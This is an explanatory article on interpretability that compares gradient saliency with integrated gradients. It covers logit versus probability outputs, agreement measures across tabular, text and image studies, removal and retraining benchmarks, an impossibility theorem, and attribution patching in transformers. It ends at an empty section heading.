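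Using the probability can therefore suppress a plateau, but only where p is close to 0 or 1. Miglani and colleagues point out that if the output levels off at a middling probability, the softmax does little to reduce the gradients there and may even amplify them relative to the rest of the path. The start of the path also matters. Subtracting 9 from m makes it run from −9 to 0, and the IG scores for p become 0.007 and 0.493, so x₂ ranks first. A network with 1,000 classes may well start in this position, because an uninformative baseline gives most classes a tiny probability.

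### Shifting all the logits together

Logits also have a weakness. Adding the same function t(x) to every logit changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of t but leaves all the probabilities the same for every input. This is because the addition multiplies each exponential in the softmax by the same number, which cancels.

Suppose the network above has z₁ = m and z₂ = 0. For z₁, the IG scores are 4 and 5 and the gradient is (0, 10), so both methods rank x₂ first. Now add 20x₁ to both logits. The IG scores for z₁ become 24 and 5 and the gradient becomes (20, 10), so both methods rank x₁ first, although the classifier's probabilities have not changed.

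Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that a single logit and its gradient mean nothing on their own. They hypothesize that the logit gradients of ordinary networks look orderly, though nothing in the softmax requires it, because the logits also unintentionally capture how likely an image is for each class. In support, they found that gradient maps improved when networks were trained to model this likelihood better, and got worse when networks were trained to model it worse. If they are right, a saliency map of a logit partly describes what images of the class look like, not only how the network tells the classes apart.

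*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) produced the problem deliberately in a large network. It altered VGG19 so that heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whatever the class, while the probabilities and the heatmaps based on them didn't change. The alteration was designed to mislead, and the heatmaps came from the last convolutional layer, not the input pixels, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training causes shifts this large.

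Lerma and Lucas (2023) argue in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that IG should use probabilities rather than logits. Two networks with identical probabilities can have different logits, so IG on a logit violates implementation invariance if the probabilities count as the network's output. They add that training compares the probabilities with the correct labels. For a correctly labelled example, the loss is −log p_c, so the gradient of that one probability captures a feature's whole effect on the loss, whereas capturing it with logits requires the gradients of all of them. They make an exception for methods that rely on a single gradient, which can vanish when the probability saturates.

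However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found in experiments that methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, while the results of plain gradient methods fluctuated between the two outputs. A benchmark can show which output helps locate the relevant pixels more reliably in its own networks, but the meaning of a single logit remains ambiguous.

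Two other outputs avoid the common shift without saturating at both ends of the path. The difference between two logits cancels t and suits questions about why the network preferred one class to another. The log of the probability also cancels t and works with any number of classes. Its gradient is the bracket in the softmax formula without the factor p_c, so it fades only when p_c approaches 1, not when the class is improbable. Lerma and Lucas tried log-probabilities with two related heatmap methods and saw little difference from ordinary probabilities in most cases. For IG the difference could be larger when the path starts at a very low probability. In the version of m that runs from −9 to 0, the IG scores for log p are 3.99 and 4.31, close to the 4 and 5 for the logit difference, while the two scores for p differ from each other by a factor of 75.

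## How closely the rankings agree on trained models

Few trained networks exactly meet the conditions for identical rankings, so researchers have to measure how closely gradient saliency and IG agree in practice. In one of the broadest comparisons, Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to models for tabular, text and image data. They measured rank correlation, the share of feature pairs that two methods put in the same order, and four kinds of agreement between top-k lists, which contain the k features with the largest absolute scores. Each of these four measures is the number of features that meet a certain condition, divided by k.

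| Measure | Condition | Loan example, k = 3 | Unrelated rankings, k = 5 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | In both lists | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | In both lists at the same position | 0 | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | In both lists with the same sign | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | In both lists with the same position and sign | 0 | 0.07 |

The third column applies the measures to the earlier loan example, assuming that the raw gradients have the same signs as the IG scores. The last column gives the averages for two random orders with random signs. These averages matter because the study's main results use k = 5 on a dataset with seven features, where any two top-five lists share at least three features. Krishna and colleagues found somewhat higher values for feature agreement and for the share of pairs in the same order than for the other measures, but random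 orders also average highest on those two, at 0.71 and 0.5.

### Agreement overall and at the top

Two rankings can correlate highly over all features and still disagree completely about the most important ones. Suppose two methods rank 100 features identically, except that the features ranked 1 to 5 swap places with those ranked 6 to 10. The two top-five lists share no features, yet Spearman's rho is 0.9985 and Kendall's tau is 0.99, because only 25 of the 4,950 pairs change order. If the top ten instead swap places with the features ranked 41 to 50, rho is still 0.81.

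Rank correlation can also be low when two methods agree on the most important features. If they rank the top ten of 100 features identically and order the other 90 at random, rho averages only 0.27 and tau 0.19. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) objects to Kendall's tau for this reason, since the order of the lowest-ranked words adds a lot of noise.

### Tables

Krishna and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a ReLU network with four hidden layers on each of two tabular datasets. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models learned to predict whether a commercial tool had rated each defendant high or low risk. German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The researchers explained the models' predictions for 1,482 defendants and 200 applicants, using 1,500 steps for IG.

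On COMPAS, the gradient and IG disagreed strongly on every measure, for every k and for both models. Gradient × input and IG agreed strongly, and so did the gradient and SmoothGrad. The pattern was generally the same on German Credit, but with more disagreement overall, perhaps because that dataset has more features.

The paper doesn't specify the baseline, whether the output was a logit or a probability, or whether rank correlation used signed scores. Displacement still explains the disagreement for the logistic regression, because nothing else can reorder the features in such a model.

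People also noticed the disagreement. In a survey, 25 participants each compared five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation. Even so, everyone who saw the gradient next to IG said the two explanations disagreed to some extent. Of the reasons participants gave for choosing IG over another method, 86% were that the IG paper was better.

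Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS. They argue that it comes mainly from what each method measures and from the baseline, not from differences in quality. To show this, they simulated data from a known formula,

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

and trained a ReLU network on 2,000 cases. On 1,000 test cases, the gradients for X₁, X₂ and X₄ were always close to 1, while IG scores from a zero baseline varied with the features' values. For a case with the values (0.5, 2, 1, 0), a network that had learned the formula perfectly would give these scores:

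| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | X₃ |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | X₂ |
| IG, average case as baseline | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.4 | X₃ |

IG's top feature matches saliency's with one baseline but not with the other. X₂ drops from first place to last when the baseline is the average input, because its value of 2 equals the average and IG gives it zero attribution.

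Koenen and Wright also correlated each feature's scores across defendants, instead of ranking the features for one defendant. By that measure, the methods that don't rely on the plain gradient agreed closely. In a linear model, changing the baseline adds the same constant to everyone's score for a feature, so the correlation across people stays at 1 even though the order of the features for each person can change.

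### Medical data

The most recent measurement is in *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (Rahman, Shuva and colleagues, 2026), which studied networks that predict young people's cognitive test scores from brain scans. It explained the networks' numerical outputs for 4,356 or 5,344 participants, depending on the types of scan. IG used 50 steps and a baseline of zero on standardised inputs. The sizes of the IG and gradient × input scores had a correlation of at least 0.96, while the saliency scores differed.

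This comparison provides little information about individual participants, because Rahman and colleagues averaged the signed scores over participants before taking absolute values. In a linear model, a feature's average IG score is its weight times its average displacement. A standardised feature has a training average of zero, so its average displacement over the test participants is also close to zero. Averaged IG scores would mostly reflect chance differences between the training and test groups, while the averaged gradient would still equal the weight. Averaging can therefore make the two methods look less alike than they are for each participant.

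Heart recordings provide indirect evidence. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) correlated each method's scores with the absolute size of the electrical signal. Spearman's rho averaged 0.69 for IG and 0.57 for gradient × input, but no more than 0.16 for the plain gradient. IG's ranking therefore follows the signal's size much more closely than the gradient's does, as we would expect if displacement drives IG's ranking. These averages don't determine how well the two rankings agree. In a single recording, the two methods' scores could have a correlation of up to 0.82 even if their correlations with the signal's size were 0.69 and 0.16.

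### Text

For text, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM to sort news articles into four topics and explained 7,600 test sentences, using 500 steps for IG. The pattern differed from the one for tabular data. The gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top 11 words, compared with about 25% expected for unrelated rankings. Among the gradient-based methods, IG had the lowest rank correlation with the others, though it was closer to them than to LIME or KernelSHAP, which estimate importance by altering the input.

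On this network, multiplying by the input seems to have changed the ranking less than averaging along the path did. Generalising from this would be risky. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found the lowest agreement in every pair of methods that included IG or gradient × input, and notes that this conflicts with Krishna and colleagues. The conflict could come from different ways of reducing a word's embedding scores to one number, since that choice alone can reverse a ranking.

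The result also depends on k, the number of words in the list. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) calls IG and gradient × input unreliable because, with one rule for choosing k, their agreement with other methods was no better than a random baseline's. With another rule, which ignored negative peaks in the scores and selected fewer words, every method beat the baseline.

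A single method can rank features differently after a model is retrained. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained each of four transformers twice on each of four datasets, changing only the random starting weights of the layers added on top. They used the L2 norm to reduce each token's scores to one number, then compared the top 25% of tokens on inputs where both versions made the same prediction. The Jaccard index averaged 0.68 for saliency and 0.56 for IG, meaning the two lists shared about 81% and 72% of their tokens, respectively. IG's results ranged from 0.35 to 0.82 across the 16 combinations of model and dataset. A difference between saliency and IG on one model may matter little if retraining changes either ranking just as much.

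### Images

Agreement was lowest for images. Krishna and colleagues explained the predictions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet, for 1,449 photographs, using 400 steps for IG. The rank correlation between IG and SmoothGrad over all pixels was 0.001, and they describe the disagreement between the other pairs of gradient-based methods as similarly high. Those pairs include gradient × input and IG, whose rankings agreed strongly on tabular data.

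If the ranking used signed scores, two methods could agree about which pixels matter and still have a correlation near zero. For example, they could give every pixel the same absolute score but with unrelated signs. The signs of the gradient and IG differ wherever a pixel's displacement is negative and its slope keeps the same sign along the path. With an average-colour baseline, about half the displacements could be negative.

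Some of the disagreement is also limited to individual pixels. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) found that smoothing the maps over large areas greatly increased the correlation between IG and gradient × input for VGG11, an 11-layer image network. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found the same for the 19-layer VGG19. The two methods may highlight similar regions even if they rank the pixels in those regions differently.

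### Each method as a linear fit

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) offer a common framework for these results. They treat each method as a linear approximation of the model, fitted over a particular neighbourhood of the input. For the gradient-based methods, the fit minimises the average squared difference between the model's gradient and the linear approximation's gradient, which is constant. The mean is the constant that minimises this difference, so each method amounts to averaging the model's gradients over its neighbourhood.

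For saliency, the neighbourhood consists of copies x + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise. The mean gradient over these copies is SmoothGrad, which approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. For IG, the copies are ξx, where ξ is a random number between 0 and 1, so they lie on the line from a zero baseline to the input. The IG score is the mean of xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ(ξx) over these copies, which is the derivative with respect to the number that multiplies each feature. If ξ stays close to 1, the result is gradient × input.

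The framework divides the methods into two families, one that adds noise to the features and one that scales them. On tabular data, only the two pairs of methods within the same family agreed strongly. On text, the gradient and gradient × input agreed fairly well despite being in different families, so the division doesn't always predict agreement.

Han and colleagues also prove that if an explanation fits the model closely in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least the distance between the model and its best linear approximation. This worst-case result doesn't predict how often saliency and IG will disagree, because the other method may not use that neighbourhood, and a poor fit may not reverse the ranking.

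Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative only if they use the same output, baseline and path. Saliency has no baseline or path, so its disagreement with IG isn't evidence that either has failed.

### Displacement, depth and confidence

Of the proposed causes, unequal displacement has the strongest evidence, because the gradient's direction can't change in the logistic regression on COMPAS. None of these studies separates the two effects in nonlinear networks. A direct test would correlate the average gradient, which leaves out displacement, first with gradient saliency and then with IG.

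The evidence on depth is weaker. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement on tabular data was similar or stronger for the neural network than for the logistic regression, but their finding describes the attribution methods as a group. Ancona and colleagues inferred that each feature's gradient at the input was very close to its average gradient in a small tanh network for MNIST digits. ResNet-18 is deeper and showed far less agreement than the tabular models, but it also takes many more input features and performs a different task. In the bias-removal experiment, gradient × input differed more from IG in VGG16 than in the much deeper ResNet-50, so depth alone doesn't determine the gap.

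If saturation causes disagreement, the rankings should agree less on confident predictions. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) divided texts into three groups by how the model's predictions changed during training. Agreement was higher for ambiguous texts, whose predictions fluctuated, than for texts the model consistently classified correctly or misclassified. This fits the saturation explanation if the model was also confident in its consistent errors. But the figures are averages over all pairs of attribution methods, so the pattern may not hold for saliency and IG.

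Training can also change how far methods agree. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* increased agreement through regularisation, which constrains a network during training, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations part of the training objective. Higher agreement doesn't by itself make either ranking more accurate. For example, if a ReLU unit is off along the whole path, saliency and IG agree perfectly because both score every feature zero, even if one feature is masking the effect of another. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that gradient-based methods neglect conflicts between features in an average of 49% of neurons in the fully connected networks it studied.

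## Which ranking better predicts the effect of removing features

In a removal test, researchers rank the features of one input, replace the top-ranked ones with a value meant to carry no information, and record the network's new output. They repeat this down the ranking, a few features at a time. A ranking does well if the output falls quickly. A common summary is the average of the drops up to a given step, called the area over the perturbation curve.

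For example, for the earlier function F = 3 tanh(x₁) + x₂ at (2, 2), IG from a zero baseline ranks x₁ first and gradient saliency ranks x₂ first. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 2.89, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 2. Setting both to zero lowers it by 4.89, so the average drop over the two steps is 3.89 in IG's order and 3.45 in saliency's. IG does better on this test, although saliency still ranks the effects of small changes correctly.

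### Choosing a replacement value

Which ranking better predicts the effect of removing features can depend on the replacement values. In the earlier linear example, F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ at (1, 2), replacing each feature with zero causes a larger drop for x₂, which matches IG's ranking from a zero baseline. If the replacement values are instead 0 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, removing x₁ causes the larger drop, as saliency predicts.

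If a function is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, a feature's IG score is exactly the change in output from resetting that feature to its baseline value. Masking features with IG's own baseline therefore favours IG. A black baseline adds to this advantage because blacking out a pixel that is already black changes nothing. Gradient saliency can still rank such pixels near the top, while IG gives them a score of zero.

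IG can still predict the effect of removing features less accurately than the gradient if features interact. For F = x₁x₂ + 0.6x₃ at (1, 1, 1), setting x₁ or x₂ to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting x₃ to zero lowers it by 0.6. The gradient is (1, 1, 0.6), which matches these effects. The IG scores from a zero baseline are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so IG ranks x₃ first although removing it has the smallest effect.

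Masked inputs also look unlike anything in the training data. A photograph with thousands of scattered black pixels may get a low class score because the network never learned to handle such images, even if the masked pixels were unimportant.

### The 2016 tests on photographs

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan and colleagues ran a removal test on GoogLeNet with 150 random photographs. They blacked out the 5,000 top-ranked pixels of each image, about a tenth of the total, in 50 steps of 100 pixels. Blacking out pixels in IG's order lowered the class probability more than doing so in the gradient's order. But black was also IG's baseline, so the test had the bias just described. They chose black because it seemed a natural way to remove a pixel's information. They acknowledged that the probability might have dropped only because the altered images were unnatural.

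Their other test needs no masking. They took 100 photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects and measured the share of each method's total attribution that fell inside the boxes. The boxes covered less than two thirds of each image, and blacking them out lowered the class probability significantly. IG placed a larger share inside the boxes than the gradient did on 82 of the 100 images. The average difference was 8.4 percentage points.

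This result suggests that IG is better at finding the object, but the object isn't always what the network used. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG also highlighted the leaf, which Sundararajan and colleagues note may contribute to the prediction. The test also doesn't control for displacement. With a black baseline, IG would place more attribution inside the boxes when they contain bright objects on dark backgrounds, even if the network's slopes were random.

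### Masking with a blurred copy

Hesse and colleagues replaced masked pixels with pixels from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, so their replacement was not IG's zero baseline. They masked a growing share of each image and measured the area under the resulting curve, using four measures:

- **Keep positive** masks pixels from the least positive score to the most positive and records the logit, which should stay high.
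- **Keep negative** does the same for negative scores, and the logit should stay low.
- **Keep absolute** masks the pixels with the smallest absolute scores first and records accuracy, which should stay high.
- **Remove absolute** masks the pixels with the largest absolute scores first, and accuracy should fall quickly.

The table gives the results for AlexNet on ImageNet, with and without bias terms.

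| | Random | Gradient | IG | Random, no biases | Gradient, no biases | IG, no biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive (higher is better) | 3.68 | 3.62 | 7.57 | 3.81 | 3.87 | 7.38 |
| Keep negative (lower is better) | 3.68 | 3.88 | 1.67 | 3.81 | 4.34 | 2.21 |
| Keep absolute (higher is better) | 14.12 | 20.78 | 25.22 | 13.52 | 19.75 | 21.79 |
| Remove absolute (lower is better) | 14.10 | 11.82 | 11.12 | 13.50 | 11.25 | 11.68 |

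On the two signed measures, the gradient does no better than a random ranking, while IG does far better. We would expect this, because a derivative's sign doesn't show whether the pixel's current value raised or lowered the logit.

The absolute measures are closer to the rankings that people usually compare, and the gradient clearly beats chance on them. For removal on the ordinary AlexNet, the gradient scores 11.82, nearly matching IG's 11.12. On the network without biases, it scores 11.25, slightly better than IG's 11.68. Hesse and colleagues don't consider the gradient competitive, because a good method should do well on all four measures. For someone who only wants to know which pixels to remove first, the remove-absolute score matters most, and it gives little reason to prefer IG.

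The network without biases also helps separate the effect of multiplying by displacement from that of averaging gradients along the path. In that network, IG equals gradient × input, so the gap between the gradient and IG columns comes from displacement alone. The gap on the keep-positive measure is 3.51, compared with 3.95 for the ordinary network, so displacement probably produces most of IG's advantage on this measure. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks have different weights.

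### Retraining after removal

To deal with unfamiliar inputs, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images.
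4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels held information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining pixels. The experiments used ResNet-50, with five networks trained for each combination of method and share of pixels removed.

A ResNet-50 trained on intact ImageNet photographs had an accuracy of 76.68%. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but retraining on such images raised it to 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held much of the information, and accuracy had fallen mostly because the altered images were unfamiliar to the network.

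They tested the gradient and IG on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). IG used a black baseline and 25 steps. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks when only a tenth of the pixels remained.

| Pixels kept | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Lowest 10% by gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
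| Lowest 10% by IG | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Highest 10% by gradient | 67.63% | 57.51% | 78.82% |
| Highest 10% by IG | 70.38% | 62.64% | 82.35% |

When Hooker and colleagues removed the top 90% of features, accuracy fell further with the gradient's ranking than with IG's on all three datasets. The gradient also did better than IG when they removed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%, but both methods did worse than random removal. When the researchers kept only the top 10% instead, IG did better than the gradient because accuracy stayed higher.

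The signs of the scores probably explain much of this. Hooker and colleagues ranked signed scores, so the lowest 10% contains the pixels with the most negative scores, not the least influential ones. Both ends of the ranking then contain pixels with large absolute scores. When the researchers squared the scores before ranking, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, both methods did slightly better than random. The poor results in the table therefore don't apply directly to gradient saliency when pixels are ranked by absolute score.

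Both methods improved much more with a version of SmoothGrad that squares the scores from 15 noisy copies of an image before averaging them. Removing the top 90% of pixels then lowered accuracy on Birdsnap to 12.40% with the gradient and 14.93% with IG, and on Food-101 to 8.34% and 27.81%. The gradient did better on both datasets, but averaging over noisy copies mattered far more in these comparisons than the choice between the gradient and IG.

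IG had weak results in other retraining experiments. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing up to 70% of the pixels in the order IG ranked them left accuracy on CIFAR-10 unchanged. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that removing the top pixels chosen by the gradient, gradient × input or IG didn't hide the object's main features. The paper notes that IG performed poorly even though it satisfies completeness and other axioms.

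### What retraining measures

Retraining solves one problem, but the researchers no longer test the network that produced the scores. As *GANMEX* points out, they then learn more about which features matter in the dataset than about a particular model.

An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows the difference retraining makes. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and added the same source of noise to all 16. They then removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the informative features. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a good score to the worst possible ranking.

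That is the right conclusion if the ranking is meant to describe the data. But a linear model fitted to these features generally gives weight to the uninformative ones because they help cancel the shared noise, as in Schwarzenberg and Castle's example. A ranking meant to describe that model should therefore give them some credit.

A retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as cues to the label, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. For example, removing the outline of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole. Random removal leaves no such pattern, which may be another reason it lowered accuracy so much. Removing the pixels ranked highest by an edge detector that ignored the network also left accuracy higher than random removal did on all three datasets, which fits this explanation.

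### Do large gradients mark informative pixels?

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) ranked pixels by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit. They trained one network on images with only the top-ranked pixels and another on images with only the bottom-ranked ones, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. The difference is positive for a useful ranking and averages zero for a random one.

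The results varied between networks. In a small fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers, pixels with large gradients were more informative than those with small ones. In a similar network trained on pictures of clothing, ranking pixels by gradient was mostly no better than ranking them at random. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, pixels with small gradients were more informative than those with large ones when fewer than 40% of the pixels remained. Gradients did much better in networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations.

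Retraining can't show which pixels the original network used, so Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative half of each image is known. That half contains a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other contains a meaningless pattern of lines, with the positions chosen at random. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy. Blacking out the pattern changed almost no predictions, but the gradients highlighted both halves.

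They attribute this to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image highlights places where useful features appear in other images. When they always put the digit in the top half, the gradients highlighted only the digit, as expected if leakage is the cause. They also proved that leakage can occur in an idealised network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. For their artificial data, an optimal classifier exists whose gradient is equally large wherever the signal could appear, including positions where the current input has no signal.

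A simple function shows how this can happen and where IG differs. Let F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, where every input has a single 1 or −1 among the five features and zeros elsewhere. The gradient is 1 for all five features, while IG from a zero baseline gives a nonzero score only to the feature that isn't zero. The other features would score zero under IG for any network on these inputs, because they equal the baseline. IG is only sure to give no credit to features without signal when their values equal the baseline. In BlockMNIST, the lines in the meaningless half aren't black, so IG could still give them credit.

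### An impossibility theorem for IG

All these tests depend on particular networks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) instead ask what an attribution can guarantee about a model when someone knows little else about it. They consider questions about changing one feature by up to some amount δ, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise the chance of approval.

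Their main theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linearity here requires only that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. IG satisfies both conditions, as does SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Gradient saliency isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The theorem also assumes, for IG, that the feature's baseline value differs from its actual value by more than δ. For both methods, it assumes that the possible models include functions that behave in any specified way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks can represent such functions if the specified behaviour is piecewise linear.

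The theorem applies to any rule that uses the feature's attribution to choose between any two behaviours of a model near the input, such as rising and falling. The rule's guaranteed accuracy for each behaviour is its lowest accuracy over all models that behave that way. By the theorem, the two guaranteed accuracies sum to at most 1, and a coin toss already achieves a sum of 1.

Two functions of one feature are enough to see why:

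f(x) = 2x

g(x) = 4x − 8 ReLU(x − 0.75)

Both f and g are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 2 at the input x = 1, so by completeness the feature has an IG score of 2 in each. But at the input, f has a slope of 2 and g has a slope of −4. The gradient therefore distinguishes them, while a rule that uses only the IG score cannot, however small δ is.

The same argument applies to rankings. In a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's slope at the input can have any value, regardless of the feature's total change from the baseline. Any saliency ranking can therefore occur with any IG ranking, so the effects of small changes can't be inferred from the IG ranking.

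Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that the gradient can perfectly distinguish features that barely affect the output from features that affect it more, provided that δ is small enough. Their claim is too strong because it uses one δ for every model in the class, and for any δ, some piecewise linear function is flat at the input but rises steeply within a distance δ of it. The claim holds if the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. The gradient then separates features that change the output by at most εδ/2 from those that change it by more than εδ, as long as δ ≤ ε/(2L).

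The theorem doesn't show that IG fails at what it is designed to do. Resetting x to its baseline lowers both f and g by 2, which matches the IG scores. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce networks like g.

### Testing the theorem on trained networks

To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used signed scores to infer whether increasing the feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and absolute scores to infer whether the output varied more than it does for 80% of features.

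IG performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular datasets, the gradient sometimes did much better, but in many cases it too failed to beat chance. On images, every method was close to random. The paper suggests that networks trained on tables are simpler, so the gradient remains a good guide over a wider range.

Displacement probably accounts for part of IG's failure. Suppose a linear model gives income a positive weight and the baseline is the average income. An applicant with a below-average income gets a negative IG score for income, although raising income would raise the output. In the test, a negative score counts as a prediction that lowering income would raise the output. Dividing the score by the displacement would give the average gradient, which has the correct sign. This problem can't occur in a linear model if every baseline value is the feature's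 minimum, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that IG generally worked better with that baseline than with the average.

For local questions, they recommend changing the feature and running the model again. This avoids relying on either ranking, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. In their example with ten pixels, detecting a 1% change in the output with over 90% reliability takes roughly 20,000 runs, if the model's slope has a known limit.

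### Benchmarks with known answers

Some newer benchmarks avoid removing features by using data for which the correct attribution is known. Because a network trained on synthetic data may not learn the formula that generated it, *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs such data with models that have hand-set weights. Each model has one specific kind of behaviour, so a failure is easier to trace to its cause.

Even with a hand-built model, a benchmark's developers must choose between local and global attribution to define the correct scores. On a linear model with positive weights, saliency would pass the test if they chose local attribution, and IG would pass if they chose global attribution.

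*AGOP-IxG* (2026) introduces an attribution method for tabular data and includes IG and gradient × input in a controlled benchmark. Both methods multiply by the displacement, so comparing them can show whether averaging gradients along the path improves the scores. However, the paper computes IG with 50 right-endpoint steps, so gradients that rise sharply at the end of the path could still distort the comparison.

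## Ranking the internal components of language models

Researchers can use the same gradient-based scores to rank the components inside a network by treating each component's output as an input feature. A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a vector called the residual stream for each token. Attention heads move information between tokens, and small networks called MLPs process each token separately. Every head and MLP reads the residual stream and adds its output back to it. Researchers studying how a model does a task look for a circuit, the small set of components and connections that accounts for most of the model's performance on that task.

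GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Activation patching tests which components this answer depends on. Researchers run the model on this clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". They then rerun the clean prompt with one component's output replaced by its output on the corrupted prompt, and measure the change in the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

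The swap can also go the other way. Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that putting a corrupted output into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting a clean output into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads could do the task alone, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring either recovers the answer.

Each swap takes a forward pass, so testing small components requires a lot of compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat each neuron at each token as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion components to test for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

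### One gradient for every component

Attribution patching estimates all the swaps at once. Let a be a component's output on the clean prompt, a′ its output on the corrupted prompt, and F the logit difference or another output. The estimated effect of the swap is

(a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. The dot product adds up the entries of the vector. Apart from its sign, this is gradient × displacement, not plain saliency, with a′ as the baseline. Replacing the single gradient with an average along a path leaves the displacement alone, so a comparison of the two versions isolates the averaging.

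Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every component using two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching for all the heads in GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt. He recommends using it to find candidates, then checking them with activation patching. Missing an important component is then worse than flagging an unimportant one, because the check only covers components that were flagged.

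### Two ways to average the gradient

If one component's activation moves in a straight line from a′ to a while later components respond normally, then by completeness the IG scores of its entries sum to the exact effect of replacing a′ with a. But moving every component separately would take no less compute than activation patching, so the practical versions move many components together.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, move the input embeddings from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, average the gradient with respect to each component's output along the way, and multiply by the difference in that output between the two prompts. This isn't exactly IG for the component, because its output needn't change at a constant rate as the embeddings move. Suppose a component computes a = x² and the model's output is a², with x at 1 on the clean prompt and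 0 on the corrupted one. Swapping the component's clean output for its corrupted one changes the model's output by 1. Using only the gradient on the clean prompt gives an estimate of 2, and averaging along the input path gives ⅔.

Marks and colleagues developed the other version at about the same time, for circuits made of learned features. According to Hanna and colleagues, it splits the residual stream and the outputs of attention blocks and MLPs into thousands of sparse features, few of which are active at once. The method moves the activations of one layer at a time in a straight line, so the passes must be repeated for every layer. In the example above, it gives the correct answer of 1. When a layer has several components, completeness guarantees only that their scores add up to the effect of moving them all together, so a component's score can still differ from the effect of swapping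 it alone.

### Saturated attention

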